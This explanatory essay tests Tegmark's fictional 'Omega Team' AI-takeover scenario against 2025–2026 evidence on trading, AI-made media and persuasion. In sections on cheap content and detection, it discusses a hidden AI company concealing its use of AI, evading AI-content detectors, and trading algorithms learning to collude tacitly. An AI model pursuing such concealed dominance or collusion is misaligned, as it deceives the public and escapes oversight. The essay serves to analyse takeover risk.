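By the end of the exchange, Davidson still thought the company would probably not outgrow the rest of the economy, but he rated its chances higher than before. In the version he found most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that can double their numbers in a month, with each later doubling faster than the last. It would need about 11 doublings to pass $400 trillion. For those to fit into six months, each would have to take about 13% less time than the one before, and the rest of the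 world would have to build almost nothing in the meantime.

The deadline is strict because, if the others caught up in AI while still owning more machines than the company, they would build more in the next round, learn more from building them and pull ahead. The calculation might underestimate the company if a much smarter AI could learn more from each machine it built. But a six-month lead is already a generous assumption, since the leading developers' public models are about two months apart, and nobody has built a factory that can reproduce itself in a month.

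Outgrowing the world wouldn't necessarily mean controlling it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet their nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating either country. Davidson answered that a country with a large enough economic advantage would eventually find a way to disable those weapons. A company would be vulnerable to force much sooner, because its own government could send soldiers to its factories while it still had only a few.

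### Cheap copies and the leader's profits

The company in Kokotajlo's scenario has to pay for its robots by selling products, including software. That income could become unreliable, because in 2026 people began using AI to make cheap copies of commercial software.

Suppose a program earns $10 million a month until somebody copies it, and almost nothing afterwards. It earns $240 million if copying takes two years, but only $10 million if copying takes a month. In the second case, the company has to release 24 times as many equally good programs to earn the same amount. A leader with a much better AI might manage that for a while. Its rivals would also struggle to copy anything that only the best AI could make, at least until their own AI caught up.

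Copying also reduces what the leader can gain by taking over an existing market. If cheap copies cut the price of a type of software by 90%, a company that wins every customer in a $300 billion market takes in only $30 billion. Most of the benefit goes to the people who use the software. Tegmark made the same point about MTurk.

For now, this probably threatens a leading AI developer less than an ordinary software company. The developer mostly sells access to an AI that runs on computers it owns or rents, so customers can't take the program apart, and people who want to copy other software may even pay it for the AI that does the work. But rivals can sell those customers a similar AI, and competition has started to affect prices. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's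 revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the reductions cost the company about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. That may be an overestimate, because lower prices probably brought in some of the extra use.

A developer could avoid the problem of copied products by selling nothing and using its AI to trade in financial markets, as Tegmark once suggested.

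## Could an AI trade its way to dominance? Market theory and trading records

Trading would suit a developer that wanted to make money without attracting attention, because a trading firm doesn't need viewers or customers and has no product that a rival can buy and take apart. The Omega Team considered trading but decided that its own products would earn more. Research on markets mostly supports that decision, because the profit from even an excellent forecast stops growing once the trader's own orders start to move the price.

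### Where trading profits come from

Anyone who beats the market average does so at the expense of someone who falls below it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why informed traders can profit at all. If share prices already reflected everything that research could find out, nobody would pay for research, and then prices couldn't reflect it. So prices have to be wrong often enough to cover the cost of studying them. In the model, each trader decides whether to buy information. Each additional informed trader makes prices more accurate and reduces what the others can gain, until the gain from being informed only just covers its cost.

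AI makes investment research cheaper. If many traders had equally good AI, prices would become more accurate and most of the profit would disappear. A developer with the only such AI could keep the profit, so it would need a lead over its competitors to profit from trading, just as it would to profit from selling films.

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green added the effect of size in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). They assume that a manager's skill earns less per dollar as a fund grows. Investors see good results and put in more money until they expect no more from the fund than from owning the market. By then the manager's skill shows up in the fees and hardly at all in the investors' returns. A manager who trades only their own money would stop growing the fund earlier, at the size that gives the largest total profit.

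### How much one forecast can earn

The amount of money a strategy can use before its own market impact removes the profit is its capacity. The usual estimate of impact is the square-root law:

impact ≈ σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the value of all trading in the share that day, and σ is the share's daily volatility, roughly how far its price moves on a typical day. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) notes that the impact doesn't depend on how long the trader takes to complete the order, so a trader can't easily reduce it by trading more slowly.

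The best test of the square-root law is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 to identify which small orders came from the same trader. Under the law, price impact grows with order size to the power of 0.5. The average power across 2,299 samples of stocks was 0.489, the same as in a simulation where the true power was exactly 0.5. The result for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

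Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66. The public data don't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to infer which orders belonged together. The study covers only one company, but the result suggests that the law isn't limited to Tokyo.

Suppose an AI knows that a share is 1% too cheap. The share has a volatility of 2%, and $1 billion of it changes hands each day. If the AI pays the full impact on every share it buys, and later sells at the correct price, its profit is:

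Q × (1% − 2% × √(Q / $1 billion))

Profit rises with the size of the order at first, but each extra dollar also raises the price paid for the rest of the shares. Profit is largest when this price impact equals two thirds of the amount by which the share was mispriced.

| Edge | Best order | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $28 million | 0.33% | $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 0.67% | $370,000 |
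| 2% | $444 million | 1.33% | $3 million |

Doubling the edge lets the AI buy four times as much and keep twice as much on each dollar, so the profit rises eightfold, but still only to $3 million.

These figures are rough. The example sets the constant in the formula to 1, but Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across individual traders, which would change the $370,000 profit to about $520,000 or $160,000 respectively. Allowing for the first shares in an order costing less than the last would raise the $370,000 to about $830,000, though the AI's selling would also move the price against it.

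One trade is a poor guide to what a firm could earn in a year. If the AI found a new 1% pricing error in each of 1,000 such shares every trading day, it would make about $93 billion a year, more than Anthropic's latest annualised revenue. It would also do a ninth of all trading in a market about the size of the American stock market.

By the same formula, an AI that knew in advance how far each of those 1,000 shares would move every day would make about $1.2 trillion a year, or just over 1% of world output, if the moves followed a normal distribution. Even this rough ceiling is too high. On days with big moves, the best order would be larger than a normal day's trading, and the square-root law has little support for orders that large. Other traders would also soon stop dealing with someone who always won. So trading in shares can't make a company larger than the rest of the economy, but a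 company that only wanted to buy studios and news channels would need much less money.

### Medallion

The best long-term public trading record belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in total. Luck isn't a plausible explanation for a thirty-year record, and neither is a rising market, since the fund gained more than 80% after fees in 2008, when American shares lost over a third of their value.

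At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Medallion has instead stayed at roughly $10 billion. Renaissance pays out the profits and had stopped managing outsiders' money in the fund by 2005, because it found that a larger fund's trades would move prices against it. Outsiders can invest in the firm's other funds, which hold their positions for longer and so can take more money. In 2020 the largest of these lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion gained 76%. Renaissance's methods evidently work far better on $10 billion than on the larger sums its clients would like to invest.

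The cube rule in the example casts doubt on the occasional claim that Medallion's size proves trading can never make anyone dominant. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, as saying that the firm is right 50.75% of the time. If gains and losses are about the same size, an AI that was right 51.5% of the time would have twice the edge and could earn eight times as much. Medallion makes about $6.6 billion a year before fees, so the AI could make about $53 billion, more than the Omega Team's films bring in. Mercer's figure was a remark rather than an audited statistic, and one formula can't describe a firm that trades in many markets. Still, Medallion's profits are limited partly by the accuracy of its forecasts, so a better forecaster would have a higher limit.

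### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Trading has already paid for one leading AI developer. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, built its strategies on deep learning, and used its profits to start DeepSeek in 2023. A Chinese business report, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), puts High-Flyer's average return for 2025 at 56.55% and the money it manages at more than 70 billion yuan, about $10 billion. Medallion is about the same size, but much of High-Flyer's money belongs to clients, so the firm keeps only part of the returns.

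The return also includes the rise in Chinese share prices that year, so a better measure of skill is the excess return, the amount by which a fund beats its index. According to 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), Chinese funds that trade by computer model beat their indexes by an average of 16.75% in 2025, but by only 3.11% in the first half of 2026. By then they managed more than 2.3 trillion yuan. Berk and Green would expect returns to shrink as the funds took in more money, although half a year is too short to rule out bad luck.

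Then in July 2026 all nine of High-Flyer's listed funds lost more than 20%. 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026) reports that the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, fell by almost 20% that month, so most of the loss probably came from the market. But the market doesn't explain everything. 李's *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%！* (2026) reports that eight of High-Flyer's nine funds were down for the year by the end of July, compared with one of 14 at a rival firm, Yanfu.

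High-Flyer's profits were enough to start DeepSeek but not to keep it at the frontier. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round with outside investors. Liang put in about 20 billion of this himself, and the other investors supplied the rest in exchange for non-voting shares. His trading fortune thus bought him control of the company, even though most of the new money came from others. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang remains committed to building AGI.

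High-Flyer used trading to pay for AI, whereas the plan considered here is for a leading developer to use its best AI to trade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not publicly known to trade in markets with their own models.

### Language models with real money

Since late 2025, several groups have given language models money to trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In the first season, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days and could borrow up to 20 times their stake. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max finished with $12,231 and a DeepSeek model with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, and the six together lost 30%.

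Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology stocks for two weeks under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Yet Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades, according to 新浪网's review of both seasons, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

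A winner's profit is weak evidence of skill. If eight models each have an even chance of making money, at least one will do so 99.6% of the time. The median model is a better guide. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests. According to ThinkAdvisor, every contest had a profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Testing a model on old prices would give much more data, but the model's training data may include what happened next. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this problem and a second one, that some studies use short test periods in which the market happened to rise.

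The largest record of live trading shows even worse results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed thousands of AI agents that people had set up to trade cryptocurrencies. In the first group, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days, and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, which would make most strategies unprofitable.

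The second group traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Fees were low, and the agents would have lost money even without them. They made a profit on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Over one week, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders.

One mistake Barton and colleagues found was that the agents typically borrowed to hold positions five times their stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. The agents also chose when to sell less well than a simple rule would have. Around 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, but about half of those ended in a loss.

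The agents ran mainly on cheap Qwen models, but when Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of the situations with leading models, they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the decisions. General intelligence seems to have helped very little with trades this short.

The newest study, *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), looks at the reasons for each trade as well as the profit. It checked 1,070 decisions by language models trading Chinese shares and found a gap in the reasoning behind 73% of them, most often because the model had too little evidence. Such trades can still make money, but the profit is then due more to luck than to skill.

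None of this rules out much better results inside a leading developer. ThinkAdvisor quotes Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, as saying that the same agents should do better in a top hedge fund, which would give them private research and faster trading. Models are also quite good at some narrower tasks. In one test ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, although a correct prediction earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

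A more basic problem is that in the contests, the model makes each trade itself. A developer would be more likely to use its AI the way Renaissance uses its mathematicians, to look for patterns and write trading programs. AI systems are already good at programming and at choosing experiments, and no public contest has tested those two skills together on this scale.

Successful AI trading might also stay hidden. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. But he expects that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

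### How a developer could earn more

The simplest way is to trade in many markets. Each share, bond, currency and commodity has its own capacity, so an AI with the same edge in ten unrelated markets earns ten times as much without forecasting any better. Few edges are unrelated, though. Many Chinese funds relied on momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. When it failed in July, funds with similar strategies all sold at the same time and deepened each other's losses.

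A developer also knows what its next model can do, and no other trader does. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described how an inventor could profit from this kind of knowledge. His example was Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, who could have speculated on the prices of cotton and cotton land and might have made more that way than from his patent. In the United States, trading on your own plans generally isn't insider trading, although trading on a customer's or a partner's secrets can be.

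The profits could be large. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after investors realised how good DeepSeek's R1 model was. A trader who had quietly bet $7.5 billion against Nvidia in advance, about a quarter of a normal day's trading in its shares, could have made more than $1 billion. That estimate allows for the bet itself moving the price by 1.5%, as the square-root law predicts at a daily volatility of 3%. There is no public evidence that High-Flyer made such a bet. A developer would rarely have such a good opportunity, and it could be wrong about how investors would react. But this edge comes directly from being ahead in AI, so it is probably the best reason to think that a developer could beat an established trading firm.

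The other possibility is that trading algorithms learn to stop competing with each other. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found this in simulated markets, where the algorithms learned by trial and error. Each algorithm knew something about an asset's value. If they competed, they would trade heavily and the price would quickly reveal what they knew. Without any agreement or communication, they learned to trade less heavily, so the price moved less and they all earned more.

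*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two ways this can happen. An algorithm may learn that heavy trading provokes the others to retaliate. This mechanism works only when prices aren't too efficient. Or the algorithms may all develop the same overcautious habit, even in an efficient market, because they learn in the same way.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to real markets. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing sellers and found that their algorithms could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they also learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. At one decision a minute, 50,000 rounds would take about half a year of stock trading. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), warned that some results of this kind disappear when the simulation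 includes random noise, which is plentiful in real markets.

Collusion also can't raise traders' joint profit above what one trader would make alone. In the example with the 1% edge, ten competing traders who all know about the mispricing would make about $108,000 between them. If they colluded perfectly by holding back their trades, they would more than triple that to $370,000, the same as a single trader's profit, but the developer's rivals would get part of it.

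Similar algorithms may also make the same mistakes. One day in March 2026, almost half of the agents in Barton and colleagues' first group bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. Of the launch-day buyers who still held it when the researchers checked, 89% had lost money.

### What regulators can see

The best order in the example, $111 million, is big enough for American regulators to notice. Under a rule from 2011, anyone who trades $20 million of listed shares in a day must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers must keep records of that trader's orders. Large investment managers also publish their American shareholdings every quarter, and anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must disclose it. These rules apply to whoever controls the accounts, so splitting the trades between shell companies wouldn't legally avoid them.

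But the rules reveal what a trader owns, not how it decides what to buy. Renaissance has published its holdings for decades, and nobody is known to have reproduced its Medallion fund from them. Surveillance is mainly for finding manipulation and insider trading, and a company that was simply better at forecasting would be doing neither.

An AI developer's trading profits would come from other investors. After the losses of July 2026, many Chinese investors blamed the funds that trade by computer, and regulators tightened the rules on them. 虎嗅网 argues that the funds made the fall worse but didn't start it, and that most of them lost money too. A company that took $50 billion a year from other investors would be a much easier target for blame and regulation, and some of those investors would know which officials to contact.

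## Does cheap AI content win an audience? Evidence from music, video and news

Selling films makes fewer enemies than taking money from other investors, but viewers have to choose to watch them. Tegmark's figures for the Omega Team's site fit well with Netflix's real revenue in 2017, which was about $11.7 billion, or $32 million a day. If the site's income grew at a steady rate between the first month and the third, it would reach $32 million a day after two months, which is when it overtakes Netflix in the story.

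The price is stranger, because Nautilus describes the site as cheaper than the competition, but a keen viewer would pay almost three times as much per hour as on Netflix. Netflix's members watched about 140 million hours a day in 2017, so the company earned roughly 23 cents an hour, while the team's price of 49 cents an episode comes to 65 cents an hour. Netflix also took ten years of streaming to approach the 150 million hours a day that the site needs after three months.

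People have enough time to watch 150 million hours of video a day. If two billion people each watch three hours a day, that is an attention share (the fraction of their total viewing that goes to one owner) of 2.5%. But to make room for it, they would have to give up something they already like.

AI makes production cheaper, but a cheap film still needs promotion, a place where people will come across it and some reputation for being worth watching. In Tegmark's scenario, the team relies on advertising, enthusiastic reviews and word of mouth. It is plausible that this would win an audience if Prometheus's series are better than Hollywood's best, as Tegmark assumes, but much less plausible if they are only cheaper.

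### How much AI work people play

In several kinds of media, people play or see far less AI work than is now available. The French music service Deezer checks uploads with its own software and reported the results in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Apple Music's head, Oliver Schusser, gave similar figures in an interview that AppleInsider summarises in *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*.

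*AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) reports an industry association's count of Chinese micro-dramas, which are short serials made mainly for phones. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language web articles and separately checked what Google shows.

| | AI share of supply | AI share of use | How they counted |
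|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, June 2026 | Over 50% of uploads on peak days | 1–3% of plays | Own detector, which misses 0.2% of AI tracks and wrongly flags under 0.01% of human ones |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | Over a third of new tracks | Under 0.5% of plays | Own detector, no error rate given |
| Chinese micro-dramas, early 2026 | Over 95% of titles | About 4% of "core plays" | Association's count, known second-hand, with "core plays" undefined |
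| Web articles, 2025 | About half of new articles | 14% of articles in Google results | Commercial detector, which misses 0.6% of AI articles and wrongly flags 4.2% of human ones |

Detection errors can't explain the gap on Deezer. If 90,000 AI tracks and as many human ones arrived in a day, the software would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones at its stated error rates. Errors matter more for the web articles, where correcting for them lowers the AI share of Google's results from 14% to about 10%. Even the corrected figure measures what Google shows rather than what people read.

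Most plays of AI music on Deezer are fake. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If the rate is still 85%, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) concludes that nobody seems very interested in hearing this music. That may be right, but Deezer's figures are a poor test because the company keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer itself attributes the low share to this. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026 and plans a switch that lets users remove them from search results too (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

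The comparison is also lopsided because the supply figure covers only new uploads, while the listening figure covers everything people play, including songs that are decades old. New human bands with no following also get very few plays. A fairer test would compare AI and human songs released by unknown artists in the same week with the same promotion.

The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, drew millions of streams within weeks in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists that had hundreds of thousands of followers. Curiosity about the controversy probably supplied some of the plays, and we can't tell from one success how many similar projects failed. Still, AI songs can evidently find listeners when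 someone recommends them.

Spotify has since made this harder. It now puts music by an artist it labels an AI persona in a listener's feed only if the listener follows the artist or searches for it. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that Spotify removed more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from its recommendations in a year. The Omega Team avoids such rules by running its own site, but must then attract every viewer itself.

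### A few hits among half a million dramas

China offers the best evidence that AI-made series can draw a large audience. Producers there released about 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025. More than 94% of the 2026 releases were AI-made. At least 600 million people have watched AI dramas, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026).

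The biggest success Xinhua describes is *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about five modern soldiers who find themselves in medieval China. A team of six, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, has made 1,000 episodes of under two minutes each. The episodes drew 4 billion views in less than three months. Another creator, working alone with no film training, made the science-fiction series *Guixu* for about $30,000 and reached 100 million views.

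Episodes of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* last only two minutes, however. If every view lasted the full two minutes, people watched about 1.6 million hours a day. The Omega Team's site would need more than 90 equally popular series running at once.

Such hits are rare. In *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*, Zhang (2026) quotes an executive at Kunlun Tech who counted about 2,450 hits among 490,000 micro-dramas, or 0.5%. Xu gives a similar share for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where 1,055 of 221,900 new AI and comic dramas passed 100 million plays in the first half of the year.

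Live-action dramas did far better than AI dramas around the Spring Festival. There were only a fiftieth as many of them, but they drew 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title. Premium AI dramas cost about a tenth as much to make as live-action ones. If that ratio held for the average title, live action got about 125 times as many plays for the same money. Even if AI dramas cost only a hundredth as much, live action would have gotten about 12 times as many.

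These averages include huge numbers of careless productions, so they are a poor guide to what one skilled studio could do. They do show that cutting production costs isn't enough to win an audience. Supply rose 17-fold while viewers' free time didn't, so the average new title was bound to find a smaller audience. A developer with the only AI that could make good series wouldn't face this glut, but one with several close rivals would.

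AI dramas may also have become more popular since the spring. Xinhua cites an estimate by the analytics firm DataEye that their market exceeded 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, with a forecast of 40 billion for the year. Zhang reports a projection of more than 120 billion yuan for all micro-dramas, so AI dramas would account for up to a third of the money. That share is hard to reconcile with their 4% of plays in the first quarter. Either the audience grew quickly or the two sources count different things.

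*The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (Yan, 2026) reports that creators of these dramas face growing problems with quality, profitability and copyright. The companies in the best position already own platforms where people can watch them. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, and its rival Kuaishou both run AI drama platforms, and Tencent launched one in September. ByteDance also develops its own AI models, so it is probably the closest real equivalent of the Omega Team's company, except that it had hundreds of millions of viewers before it had the models.

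### Sora and YouTube

OpenAI tried to build an audience for video made with its own AI through Sora, an app launched in autumn 2025 that let people generate short clips and share them in a feed. Sora soon reached the top of the American App Store, but downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026). Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app.

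Sora failed even though OpenAI had a leading video model, a famous name and 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, advantages that most studios lack. People tried the app, but most didn't keep coming back. However, Sora's clips lasted only 15 to 25 seconds and were made by ordinary users, so its failure doesn't show whether people would return for well-written series.

AI video was also expensive to produce. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and OpenAI reportedly moved its computing power to a new model for coding and business products. A developer has to weigh each film against the improvements it could make to its AI with the same computers. The Omega Team faces this choice too, since its AI needs computing power to redesign itself, but Tegmark barely considers it in his account of the film business.

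AI video does better on YouTube, where the audience already exists. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new account, watched the first 500 short videos YouTube offered, and judged 104 (21%) to be AI-generated. It also examined 15,000 of the most popular channels and found 278 that published only low-quality AI video. Kapwing estimated that these channels together earned about $117 million a year. Its staff classified the videos by eye and gave no error rate, and one new account's feed may differ from what regular users see.

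| | Approximate revenue per day |
|---|---|
| Netflix, 2025 | $124 million |
| Omega Team, third month | $100 million |
| All Chinese AI short dramas, January to May 2026 | $22 million |
| The 278 AI channels on YouTube | $320,000 |
| Sora's in-app purchases | $12,000 |

Netflix's revenue has almost quadrupled since Tegmark wrote the story, so the team would now need slightly more than three months to overtake it. The entire Chinese AI drama industry has hundreds of millions of viewers and established platforms, but it earns less than a quarter of what the team's site earns in the story.

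### Can people tell, and do they mind?

People are bad at recognising AI work. In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos played three songs, two of them by AI, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were AI-generated. Deezer (2025), which paid for the survey, reported that 97% failed. If a single mistake counted as failure, one in eight people would have passed by guessing at random. Only 3% passed, so something about those songs misled people, but a test with three songs can't show how often AI music does so in general.

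For *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to distinguish poems by well-known poets from poems by ChatGPT. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems, and gave lower ratings when told that an AI was the author.

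The same happens with news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). People thought a headline was less accurate and were less willing to share it when it had an AI label, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. Readers mostly assumed the label meant an AI had done all the work, so a publisher could reduce the effect by explaining what its journalists did.

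So a studio benefits from hiding its use of AI, and most of its customers won't notice. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated songs. But of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one in their playlists. The two figures come from different groups, and one song in a playlist doesn't amount to much listening. Still, many people have chosen AI music without knowing it.

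People also probably avoid AI music less often than they say they would. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, but they can only do so if they recognise the song as AI-generated or someone has labelled it. Apple announced in August 2026 that it would show listeners a "Made With AI" label, and it already requires record labels and distributors to disclose AI use.

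Software is much better than people at finding AI music. Deezer's detector looks for traces that a generator leaves in the sound, which people usually can't hear. Its researchers described an early version in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025). They reported 99.8% accuracy but warned that a detector could fail on altered audio or on music from a generator that was new to it.

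*Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI-music detector on 40 hours of real television broadcasts, where people often talk over the music. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many AI clips it finds with how often its alarms are right, fell from 0.99 on clean songs to 0.19 on the broadcasts. Training it on mixtures of music and speech raised the score only to 0.47. The recordings were low quality, as is normal in broadcast monitoring, so the results are close to a worst case.

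The Omega Team would have an advantage in avoiding detection because nobody outside the team has a sample of Prometheus's work that they know to be AI-made. A detector trained on public generators might find nothing. But the team's site publishes thousands of hours of clean video from one source, which investigators would want. They also wouldn't need to analyze the files if they could see that the supposed studios had no animators.

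The team's cover story also reduces the risk. Its company uses the slogan "Channeling the world's creative talent" but admits to using advanced technology, so viewers who learned that AI had helped with the animation might not feel very deceived. Learning that the foreign studios were fake would be worse. None of these experiments measures how people react when they discover such a deception after months of watching, so the damage would probably be greater than the measured label effects.

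### Would people trust free AI-assisted news?

The team's news channels can be free, but this is a limited advantage because most of the audience already gets its news free. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that only 18% of people in 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the past year. A new channel therefore has to offer something better than the free news people already get.

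Across the 48 countries and territories in the same survey, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, a figure unchanged for three years. With trust this low, a new source could become the most trusted if people trusted it more than the existing channels, even if many still didn't trust it.

Using AI would make this harder if viewers knew about it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* surveyed about 12,000 people in six countries on how comfortable they were with different ways of making news.

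| Who makes the news | People comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly people, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely people | 62% |

The Omega Team's channels would look like the third kind, since they employ real reporters and use Prometheus to find stories. Disclosing this would lose them some goodwill, but far less than replacing the reporters would. The survey records what people say about news in general, and someone who dislikes the idea of AI news might still watch a channel that was right more often than its rivals.

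In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed AI-written news articles to 1,483 Americans. People trusted the publisher less when a label disclosed the AI, although they didn't consider the articles less accurate or less fair. Most of that loss of trust disappeared when the article listed its sources, which suggests that good evidence can make up for an AI label. The team's channels have plenty of money for reporting, so they could afford to document every story thoroughly.

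Public broadcasters show that news organisations can be free, well funded and trusted. The BBC is among the most trusted news sources in Britain in the Reuters Institute's surveys, but it has been building its reputation for about a century, and people know who pays for it. Tegmark gives his channels about a year to build theirs. They might manage it by breaking important stories that turned out to be true, which Prometheus is meant to help them do. There is no public example yet of an AI-assisted newcomer winning trust this way across a whole country, let alone in many countries at once.

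The hidden owner is a bigger weakness for the news channels than for the film site. Viewers can still enjoy a cartoon after they learn who made it. But if a news channel had exposed other people's secrets while hiding its own owner, its audience would have good reason to doubt all its reporting, including the true stories.

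## Experiments on AI persuasion

An audience is only useful to the company if its films and news channels change what people think. There are two old reasons to doubt that an AI could do this on a large scale.

One objection is that leaders have mostly moved people by their presence, their speeches and their record. Napoleon's soldiers followed him partly because they had seen him win, and a machine that communicates by text or video has no such record. It could hire a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal. It is also unclear how an AI would learn to handle people, which takes humans years of practice and which many clever people never learn.

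Mass persuasion usually achieves little. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. In the Omega Team scenario, the team's parties win landslides, so its messages would have to work far better than political advertising does.

Needing a front man is less of a problem for a company than for an AI acting alone, because its owners are people and can back candidates who have their own reputations. Experiments can test the other doubts, and researchers have run many since 2024.

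### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, and preregistered them by recording its plans before collecting any data. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revision in November added a long-term follow-up.

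In the first three experiments, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to change their minds, and rated the proposal again. Volunteers were randomly assigned a person or an AI as their partner and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasion effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups.

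The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Most competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
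| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
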